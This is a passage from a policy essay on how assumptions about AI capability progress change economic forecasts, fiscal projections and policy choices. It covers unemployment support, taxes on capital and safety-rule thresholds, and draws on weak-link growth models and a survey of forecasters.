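Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not show what people do with such an AI. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave researchers eight hours to speed up a program that adapts AI models. Some worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain from switching models, but it comes from a single task well suited to AI, and the researchers' employer would benefit only if the program's slowness had been delaying its other work.

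None of the models that Hong tried met her employer's standard, so a firm that needs work of that standard still has to pay someone to check and correct the results, whatever the models score. To estimate output, forecasters need to know how much of that person's time AI saves, how many firms use it and what they do with the savings. A budget office that adopted the seven-month trend could project when AI will be able to finish a year-long software project, but it still wouldn't have a figure for productivity growth in that year.

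## How much faster capabilities would change economic estimates

The strongest argument for assuming that AI's capabilities stay fixed over ten years is that firms need years to reorganise around a new technology, and that the tasks AI cannot do limit what firms gain from using it on other tasks. If so, the capabilities of the models available in 2034 would hardly affect output in 2036.

### When half the work becomes free

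Suppose a company of 100 people makes fitted kitchens. Fifty design them and fifty install them, and each kitchen takes equal amounts of both kinds of work. Then AI becomes able to do all the design work at no cost. If the designers retrain as fitters, the company can install twice as many kitchens. It can't install more than that, however good the design software becomes, because each kitchen still takes as long to install. If the designers leave instead, the company installs the same number of kitchens and saves only their wages.

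The same arithmetic works for a whole economy. If half of all tasks become free and the other half stay as they are and nothing can replace them, output at most doubles. In general,

largest possible output ÷ present output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work that becomes free).

The limit is 2 when half of the work is automated, 10 at 90 percent and 20 at 95 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles the limit, just as automating the first half of the work did.

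Real tasks are a little more flexible. If design is free, customers may choose cabinets that take less time to fit. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, tasks have to combine in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set it at 0.3 and call tasks "weak links", because the scarcest ones hold back total output. Their formula for tasks that become free is

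output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where *s* is those tasks' share of all costs and σ is the elasticity. The table shows the resulting gain in output.

| What becomes free | Share of costs | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 percent | 0.9 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| Cognitive work | one third | 19 percent | 50 percent | 238 percent |
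| Half of all tasks | one half | 35 percent | 100 percent | 700 percent |

According to the software row, unlimited free software would barely raise output unless it also helped to automate other work. The time-horizon trend comes mostly from software tasks, so estimating economic growth directly from it could be misleading.

The row for cognitive work is easier to misread. Jones and Tonetti round the gain to 18 percent, but they assume that the displaced workers, about half of all paid labour in this example, stay idle. In the same model, if all of them moved to the remaining human jobs and did those as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48 percent. If investment then kept capital growing in line with output, output would end up about 2.7 times its old level. The 18 percent figure therefore describes an economy that hasn't adjusted yet. It may still be the better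 guide to the first ten years, because many displaced workers would do the remaining jobs less well than the people already in them, and building that much capital takes a long time.

### Weak links over time

The weak-link model's results for past growth count against assessments that assume fixed AI capabilities. Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any more tasks. They estimate that US businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Making machines better at tasks they already do soon stops helping much, and most of the growth came from machines taking over work that people used to do.

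The estimate depends on an unusual source of data, ChatGPT, which the two economists asked to list the important tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in each period. Using these data, they find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points and most of the result disappears.

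They also simulate the future, in a model where automation speeds up research and research produces better machines.

| | Machines improve as they have across business | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual improvement relative to workers | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Annual growth in 2040 | just over 2 percent | almost 10 percent |
| Later | 2.5 percent in 2075 | income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

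Both columns have the same weak links, with an elasticity of 0.3. Their results differ because they are based on different assumptions about how fast machine capabilities improve. Bottlenecks slow growth in both cases, but the results still differ in 2040.

Jones and Tonetti treat the two columns as extremes and expect a mixture, so neither is a forecast. In the fast case, growth is already 4.2 percent a year when the simulation starts, around 2020, which is about twice the rate they take as their starting trend. The figures are also preliminary. An earlier version of the slow case, quoted in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), has output only 4 percent higher by 2040. By July the fastest case reached 13 percent growth in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come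 sooner and growth to reach at least 30 percent by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* traces much of the wider disagreement to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint.

In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the large gains arrive late because growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. This supports modest growth estimates for the next ten years, but AI's progress still matters because it determines when machines can take over the remaining tasks.

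### Models in which capability drives growth

Other economists model AI that eventually has no weak links. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) rank human tasks by complexity and assume that computers can do increasingly complex ones. The effect on wages depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it does, machines eventually reach it, people are no longer needed for production, and wages collapse. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can keep rising. Karger and colleagues cite related work by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year once AI can do the work of most people.

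Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds the cost of reaching full automation. Investors pay for chips and research, the extra computing power automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. Users can change assumptions, such as how much computing power full automation needs, and see how the projected path changes. Unlike official baselines, GATE links trends in computing power directly to output. Jones and Tonetti list work by Epoch AI and by Korinek and Suh among the studies in which automating both production and research could lead to explosive growth.

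Research matters so much because its results help with the next round of research. Jones and Tonetti express the strength of this loop as a single number, Φ. If output rises by 1 percent and research spending rises with it, the new ideas eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. When Φ is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and growth settles at

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ).

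When Φ is above 1, each round adds more than the last and growth has no limit. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 2.06 if all machines improve like computers and 0.95 if they improve as in the past. With population growth of 1 percent, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, while 0.90 gives only 9 percent. No one can measure Φ that precisely, so the long-run figure means little. Growth also approaches it so slowly that it is still only 2.5 percent in 2075.

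AI research might have its own, faster feedback loop, because improving software takes less time than improving factories. Barhoumi and colleagues summarise work by Tom Davidson and others in which AI automates AI research. Progress could then accelerate explosively, or it could level off because good ideas become harder to find and someone has to check that they work. The outcome depends on how strongly each advance helps with the next.

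| Model | Key assumption | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Weak links, past pattern | Machines gain on people slowly | 2.5 percent by 2075 |
| Weak links, computer pattern | Machines gain on people quickly | Almost 10 percent by 2040 |
| Korinek's AGI scenarios | AI can do the work of most or all people | Above 18 percent a year |
| GATE | Computing power buys automation, which pays for more | Explosive growth possible |
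| Automated AI research | AI improves AI | Bounded or explosive |

Even economists who think explosive growth is possible are not sure it will happen. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance at roughly 50 percent by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, according to Karger and colleagues. Regulation or physical limits could still prevent it. The 18 percent figure assumes AI can do nearly everything, while the 2.5 percent figure assumes the economy still needs people for many tasks. Which figure to use for 2036 depends on how much of the work AI will be able to do by then.

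### Organisations as the bottleneck

Some of the best-known sceptics about rapid economic change still expect AI to keep improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to improve quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will limit how fast the economy changes. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

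Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, so patients see little benefit at first. They think most people who point this out end their analysis too early. Regulators could ask whether simulations might replace part of a trial, or redesign the approval process to handle more candidates. Bottlenecks of this kind are rules or habits that a country can change, perhaps with help from better AI.

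They also doubt that AI is close to automating its own research. In their first open-ended tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected. They see a growing gap between AI's results on work that a program can check and its results on other work, which would weaken the research loop in the models above. But they take the possibility of automated AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests with newer models.

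Their position supports an assessment based on fixed capabilities less than it first appears. They rank organisational change above capability as a cause of delay, but they don't estimate growth or the length of the delay. A firm that finishes reorganising in 2032 will presumably use the models available then rather than the ones it started with.

### What forecasters expect at each level of AI

The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closest to measuring how much economic forecasts depend on the assumed pace of AI progress, because the same people forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. It ran between October 2025 and February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. Morningstar and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* quote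 some of the longer-range median forecasts.

| Economists' median forecast (percent) | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Labour's share of output, 2050 | 52 | 50 | 45 |

Going from slow to rapid progress adds 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in the late 2020s, 13 times the increase the Congressional Budget Office expects from AI. It also lowers labour-force participation in 2050 by 4.2 points, or about 11 million people at the current population. The unemployment rate hardly changes, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

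These gaps probably understate the effect of capability. The growth figure for 2025–2029 includes years before AI reaches the level described. The scenarios also specify AI's abilities only for 2030, so an economist forecasting the late 2040s could assume that AI kept improving for 20 years even after a slow start.

The economists' overall forecast for the late 2020s is 2.5 percent. It matches an average of their three conditional medians, weighted by the probabilities they gave:

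0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent.

Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare with this figure lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The economists expect growth in that range if AI progress is slow. The official forecasters could have reached their numbers by assuming that progress is certain to be slow, though they may have had other reasons.

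The AI experts expect about the same pace of progress as the economists, giving a 62 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress, compared with the economists' 61 percent. They differ more about the economic results. Karger and colleagues report that, under rapid progress, the AI experts' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s is 5.3 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for the skilled forecasters and 3.5 percent for the economists. None of these medians comes near the explosive growth in the models. The economists' reasons for expecting less, as the paper summarises them, include slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants. The economists' typical 80 percent interval is wide, however, running from 1 to 7 percent.

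Karger and colleagues find that only about 5 percent of the spread in the economists' forecasts of growth by 2030 comes from the difference between rapid progress and the two slower scenarios combined. The other 95 percent is the range of outcomes at a given level of AI. This is the best evidence for ignoring capability, but much of that 95 percent is ordinary uncertainty about recessions and the like, which would remain even if everyone knew how good AI would be. A baseline also shows a central figure, which still moves by more than a point between scenarios. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be about technology, because two people who both assumed rapid progress could have pictured robots with very different abilities.

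Economists in the survey gave the slow-progress scenario a 39 percent chance. Since then, the best models have gone well beyond the programming ability described in that scenario, as measured by software tests. AI is further behind in robotics and open-ended research, so slow progress is still possible overall, but the same economists would probably consider it less likely today.

### What adoption looks like so far

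Business results support the argument that gains from AI depend on organisational change. The consultancy McKinsey reports that AI is now the top technology spending priority for many organisations but that results still fall short of leaders' ambitions. Individual workers become more productive, but the company gains little that lasts if the rest of the organisation stays the same. The companies furthest ahead redesign whole processes around AI.

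Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to adoption. The cost of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99 percent, according to Barhoumi and colleagues. Participants in the IMF workshop put more weight on unclear regulation, compliance costs, managers' caution and a lack of trust. A much more reliable model would increase trust and perhaps make managers less cautious, but it would not settle who is liable when something goes wrong.

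The evidence on jobs is mixed. One study that Karger and colleagues review found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed US occupations. A Danish study found a similar fall but no strong link to whether the employer had adopted AI. A third study found that employment in the most exposed US industries had lagged but wages had not fallen.

Economists expect adoption to depend heavily on capability. Generative AI assisted with an estimated 3.35 percent of American work hours in 2024. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect that share to reach 8 percent in 2030 if progress is slow, 13 percent if it is moderate and 24 percent if it is rapid. An economist who assumes models won't improve therefore shouldn't use an adoption forecast that assumes they will, and to be consistent would assume 8 percent or less.

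### When an estimate can leave capability out

Whether an estimate can hold AI capabilities fixed depends on the delay between a new ability and its effect on output. If the delay is ten years, output in 2036 reflects what AI could do in 2026, and holding capabilities fixed at the 2026 level is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a delay of three to five years for some medical uses, so for those uses hospitals in 2036 would have AI from 2031 to 2033. A software firm that already works with agents may need only a few weeks to switch to a better model.

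An economist can therefore safely ignore improvements in AI when forecasting output one or two years ahead, except for the investment that expected progress brings forward. They can also ignore them in industries where approval or construction takes most of a decade, and in work such as plumbing for as long as robots remain poor at it. An estimate for the whole economy combines long and short delays between improvements in AI and their effect on output, so holding capability fixed for ten years is a cautious approximation, with an error that grows towards the end of the period. The same assumption in a debt projection to 2056 would be justified only if the delay were 30 years.

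The approximation also gets worse as AI takes over more of the work. If AI does 20 percent of all tasks for free, raising that share to 25 percent lifts the limit on output from 1.25 to 1.33 times its original level, a gain of about 7 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles the limit. Small advances matter most when few tasks are left, so ignoring them could be reasonable in 2026 but lead to large errors by 2034.

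Security assessments cannot rely on this defence. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because an attacker has to break only one of them. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering would add little to output in his model, but an attacker could still use it to bring down part of the financial system.

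## How the assumption about capabilities changes the policy advice

Only four of the 13 assessments in the table describe what AI will be able to do, and none of those descriptions goes beyond the early 2030s.

| Assessment | Evidence up to | Final year | Kind | What AI can do in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | December 2025 | 2036 | Fixed | About what it could do in 2025 |
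| White House growth forecast | Mid-2025 | 2036 | Unstated | Not described |
| Office for Budget Responsibility forecast | November 2025 | 2030–31 | Fixed | About what it could do in 2025 |
| Acemoglu | Early 2023 | About 2034 | Fixed | What it could do in early 2023 |
| Arnon | Early 2023 | 2075 | Mixed | Mostly the same tasks, with larger savings |
| Dynan and colleagues | Mid-2026 | 2056 | Unstated | Not described |
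| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2026 | 2035 | Mostly fixed | Current abilities, plus technology's usual progress |
| IMF *World Economic Outlook* | October 2026 | 2031 | Unstated | Not described |
| Federal Reserve staff scenarios | November 2026 | None given | Unstated | Not described |
| IMF workshop | December 2025 | Early 2030s | Explicit | Most human work |
| OECD paths | October 2025 | 2030 | Explicit | Four levels, from that of 2025 to superhuman |
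| UK *AI Scenarios 2030* | June 2026 | 2030 | Explicit | Three levels, all above that of 2026 |
| Karger and colleagues | February 2026 | 2050 | Explicit to 2030 | Three levels in 2030, undefined afterwards |

A government that wants advice about 2036 can use a baseline that extends to that year but leaves out improvements in AI, or a scenario that includes them but ends about five years earlier.

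### How much revenue to count on

Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington, advises Congress not to expect AI to fix the federal debt. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, reach this conclusion by applying the budget office's rules of thumb to Arnon's productivity projection. In their calculation, by 2035 AI raises output by about 1.9 percent and lowers federal debt by $435 billion, roughly 1 percent of a year's output. The reduction in the annual deficit is given as 0.3 percent of output in the memo's text but 0.1 percent in a footnote.

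The advice therefore rests on ratings of what the models of early 2023 could do, and on the assumption that savings grow slowly. Gaudette and Moller also cite an estimate from the Budget Lab at Yale that assumes better AI, because it uses the middle case from the survey by Karger and colleagues. In that estimate, the deficit shrinks by 1.6 percent of output, or by 0.8 percent after allowing for people who leave the labour force and for spending on displaced workers. The two estimates come from different models, but much of the gap between them comes from how much AI raises growth in each. Harris and colleagues find that growth affects projected deficits far more than any other variable in their model.

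The conclusion still holds if AI progresses moderately. CBO (2026) projects a deficit of 6.7 percent of output in 2036, so even the higher estimate would leave a deficit of about 5 percent. With debt at 120 percent of output and a deficit before interest of 2.1 percent, growth would have to exceed the interest rate by about 1.8 percentage points to stop the debt ratio from rising. In the projection the two rates are roughly equal, and CBO expects interest rates to rise about as much as productivity growth does. But the memo's claim that tough policy decisions are "the only path to a sustainable fiscal future" is too strong, because in one version of the "capital wins" case, debt ends up below its present level without any new law.

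Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues for caution on different grounds in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. US output per hour grew by 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Luck attributes most of the increase to firms shedding workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021. None of the six measures of AI exposure he tried predicted which industries had cut hours or become more productive. If the whole labour-driven gain reversed, the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than forecast.

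This is a good reason not to extend the recent trend, but weak evidence about future AI, because the detailed industry data end in 2024. It also makes the budget office's deficit forecast look more dependent on AI than it is. CSIS cites the office's rule that 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth changes the ten-year deficit by about $300 billion. By that rule, a $2.2 trillion error corresponds to about 0.7 points, seven times what the office attributes to AI.

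Explicit scenarios would let a treasury separate the revenue it can rely on from revenue that depends on faster progress in AI. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expect growth to be 0.6 percentage points higher with moderate progress in AI than with slow progress. If that gap lasted ten years and came entirely from productivity, it would be worth about $1.8 trillion by the same rule. A cautious treasury could budget for slow progress and decide how to use any extra revenue once it arrives.

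### Support for people who lose their jobs

If AI replaces only some kinds of work, displaced workers mainly need help finding other jobs. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* defends ordinary labor market policies by citing industrial robots, which lowered US employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment. But those robots could do only a few factory tasks, so the precedent is less reassuring about AI that could do most office work.

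Elmendorf, one of the economists behind the "capital wins" scenario, told The Center Square that he would start with training and job placement. He would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, a lapsed programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and open it to people who lose jobs for any reason. The programme received $633.6 million in 2021 and served 107,454 workers, about $5,900 per worker.

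Retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for. In the "job losses" scenario, Dynan and colleagues consider longer unemployment benefits, since the usual 26 weeks may be too short for someone changing occupation, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. In "capital wins" there is a permanent shortage of jobs, so they also consider public employment, a basic income and earlier retirement. A basic income of $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

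Lowering the retirement age would reverse current policy. The United States has raised the age for a full public pension from 65 to 67, partly to limit the cost of an ageing population. If AI causes a lasting shortage of work, lowering the age could free jobs for younger people. The case for raising or lowering the age therefore depends on whether AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

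Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June for AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year. It proposes training grants and wage insurance at about 5 percent unemployment, longer benefits at about 10 percent, and lasting income support if unemployment passes its historical peak. It warns that some of the early measures could do harm later because they tie income more closely to employment, and a government may by then need to loosen that tie.

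### Whether to move taxes from wages to capital

The case for taxing capital more depends on how much income AI moves away from wages. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect labour to receive 52 percent of output in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 45 percent if it is rapid. At the tax rates that Dynan and colleagues use, 25.9 percent for mixed income and 15 percent for capital income, moving 7 percent of output from wages to capital would cost the government

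7 × (0.259 − 0.15) = 0.8 percent of output a year.

A tax increase of ordinary size could cover that. If labour's share fell from 52 percent almost to zero, the revenue loss would be about 5.7 percent of output, or roughly a third of present federal revenue.

A Brookings report by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood is based on something close to the second case. They call for "ambitious fiscal innovation", according to Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* (2026), and predict that capital will eventually receive nearly all income. That requires AI that can replace most workers, so a finance minister who expects AI to remain an assistant has little reason to follow their advice yet. Anthropic puts new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use in its highest tier and says it is not ready to recommend any of them.

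Some politicians would act sooner. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (September 2026) announces a bill under which the companies that gain most from AI would pay into a trust fund for workers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes a much larger proposal, in which the government would take half the equity of any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. A public fund would hold the shares and pay Americans an annual 5 percent dividend.

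Higher taxes on capital discourage saving and investment, and owners can move capital abroad. Taxing consumption would let a government wait longer, because it could still collect revenue from extraordinary AI profits when the owners spent them.

### When to set safety and security rules

Attackers adopt new AI quickly, so security rules have to keep up with the most capable systems. Writing such rules requires some view of which abilities would be dangerous, but not necessarily of when AI will have them. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) suggests naming a "tripwire" capability, such as expertise that would help people build weapons of mass destruction, and requiring extra safeguards for any model that has it, so that developers of weaker models would not have to add them.

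US policy has partly followed this approach and partly been improvised. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a policy of "trust but verify" without endorsing any particular bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models. The federal government concentrated on removing rules it considered burdensome, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. Then, in June 2026, it effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. The administration had not expected to need such controls and created them within weeks of needing them, without publishing a threshold that developers could plan around.

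### Two errors and what they cost

A government can prepare for progress that does not come, or fail to prepare for progress that does.

| Decision | Preparing for progress that does not come | Failing to prepare for progress that does |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More debt, or sudden cuts later | Higher taxes or poorer services than necessary |
| Unemployment support | Spending on programmes with few users | Long spells without work, lower pay, worse health |
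| Taxes on capital | Less investment | Falling revenue, and owners with more power to resist taxation |
| Safety rules | Delayed products and compliance costs | Harm that may be impossible to reverse |

In a country with high debt, overestimating revenue is probably worse than underestimating it, since a government can spend an unexpected surplus more easily than it can withdraw a pension increase. But underestimating revenue can also do lasting harm. If a treasury cuts school budgets as a result, a later surplus does not undo the years children have already spent in larger classes.

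For unemployment support, the second error looks worse. Running Trade Adjustment Assistance at ten times its 2021 budget would cost about $63 billion over a decade, roughly a fifth of the change in the deficit from a 0.1-point error in productivity growth. Much of that money would still help people who lose jobs for other reasons. Dynan and colleagues review evidence that laid-off workers often earn less for years, and that men who lose long-held jobs are much more likely to die in the following year. In the "job losses" scenario, AI affects three million people at any one time. By comparison, competition from China eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million US manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007. But very generous benefits would be costly even without AI, and could lead some people to search less hard for work.

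The comparison is less clear for taxes and depends on the size of the policy. A government that bought small amounts of shares would lose little if AI fell short of expectations. But the prospect of giving up half a company could discourage investment immediately, even if AI never replaced many workers. Waiting is also risky, because people who by then receive most of the country's income may be able to block a tax that would have passed earlier.

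A narrow rule for models that could help make a biological weapon does little harm if no such model appears. If one does appear, not having the rule could lead to many deaths. But a slow licensing process for every new model could itself cause deaths, for example by delaying a system that diagnoses cancer better than doctors.

Officials who have to use the same baseline for every decision will therefore be imprudent about some of them, because caution about revenue means assuming AI will be less capable, while caution about jobs or security means assuming it will be highly capable. Third Way more or less uses a different assumption for each purpose. Its budget memo forecasts modest gains, yet its *AI Disruption Plan* calls for a national minimum unemployment benefit and automatic increases in support when layoffs rise.

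### Policies that work in every scenario

Collecting better data is the least controversial proposal. CSIS supports the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would widen federal data collection on AI and require an annual report on AI's effects on the labour force. Another bipartisan bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make companies report layoffs caused by AI, but The Center Square reported in July that it had stalled in committee. Elmendorf favours more data but doubts that anyone can reliably separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost for other reasons.

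Improving unemployment insurance also makes sense however AI develops. Many states still use old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency benefits during the pandemic. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for better support after any job loss, and *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) calls uncertainty about AI "no excuse" for failing to help workers now.

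The main objection is that such policies may be too small for the worst cases. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance was meant for temporary losses of income, not for a lasting change in which jobs exist. A policy can also appear to work in every scenario because the difficult scenarios were left out. Even the most disruptive of the four futures that Dynan and colleagues describe has only 6 percent fewer workers, so a policy that suited all four could still fail if AI took over most jobs.

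### Rules that wait for a threshold

Lawmakers who disagree about how AI will affect jobs can still agree on a policy that takes effect only if unemployment reaches a set level. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced in October, would change the triggers for extended unemployment benefits and have the federal government pay for them in full. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The extended benefits would cost almost nothing if unemployment stayed low.

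But an unemployment threshold of 8.5 percent is a poor way to detect the harm that worries the bill's supporters. CBO projects unemployment of 4.2 percent in 2032. The "job losses" scenario would add one percentage point and the "capital wins" scenario two, for a maximum of 6.2 percent. AI could permanently displace 6 percent of workers without most states ever reaching the threshold, because two-thirds of those workers would have left the labour force and would no longer count as unemployed. The 10 percent level in Anthropic's framework has the same weakness, although Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, labour-force participation and labour's share of income.

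Alex Bores, a New York politician, proposed a broader set of triggers in April. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes payments that start only if AI "meaningfully displaces" workers, funded partly by a tax on AI use and by public stakes in AI companies. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists the proposed signals: a sustained fall in labour-force participation, falling pay in affected industries, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without new jobs. These signals would detect "capital wins" earlier than unemployment would. They could also cause false alarms, because participation falls as a population ages. Someone would also have to decide whether AI had caused the productivity growth.

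Some measures have to be set up before there are signs of disruption. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for every American and wants them opened before any disruption is visible, because savings need years to grow. Dynan and colleagues similarly suggest that the public start buying small amounts of shares now, or that a law be written under which purchases begin once capital's share of income exceeds a set level. However, a future Congress could repeal such a law, and the owners of capital would have strong reason to lobby for repeal.

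Thresholds for safety rules can trigger action sooner, since testers can examine a model before its release, but they are also harder to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal rules because the proposal specifies how it would override state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the tests or the institutions that would apply them. Leaving the thresholds to developers has not worked well either. ARI reports that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

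### Revising baselines on a schedule

Budget forecasters already revise their forecasts regularly. CBO (2026) updated its September 2025 forecast in January and published the full outlook in February. The January document attributes the changes to the government shutdown, tariffs and immigration, and does not list progress in AI as a reason. Regular revision therefore does not guarantee that forecasters will check whether AI has become more capable since their last forecast.

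A forecaster who updates every year can still repeat the same mistake. Suppose the budget office revises its view of AI each January but always assumes no improvement after that date. Its forecast for the coming year will be nearly right each time, but its forecast for the tenth year will always omit ten years of progress. As with the annual job projections, revision mainly helps with decisions that can also change every year. It does little for long commitments such as a 30-year bond or a pension promise.

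Safety laws also need revision because a threshold can become both too narrow and too broad. LawAI, a legal research group, explained in comments on the draft California report that a rule based on the computing power used in training may miss smaller models that better methods have made dangerous. It may also keep burdening older kinds of model after everyone agrees they are safe. The group warned that legislators tend to leave out a way to update the rules unless somebody campaigns for it. But frequent updates would make it harder for companies to plan, and each update would give lobbyists a new chance to weaken the threshold.
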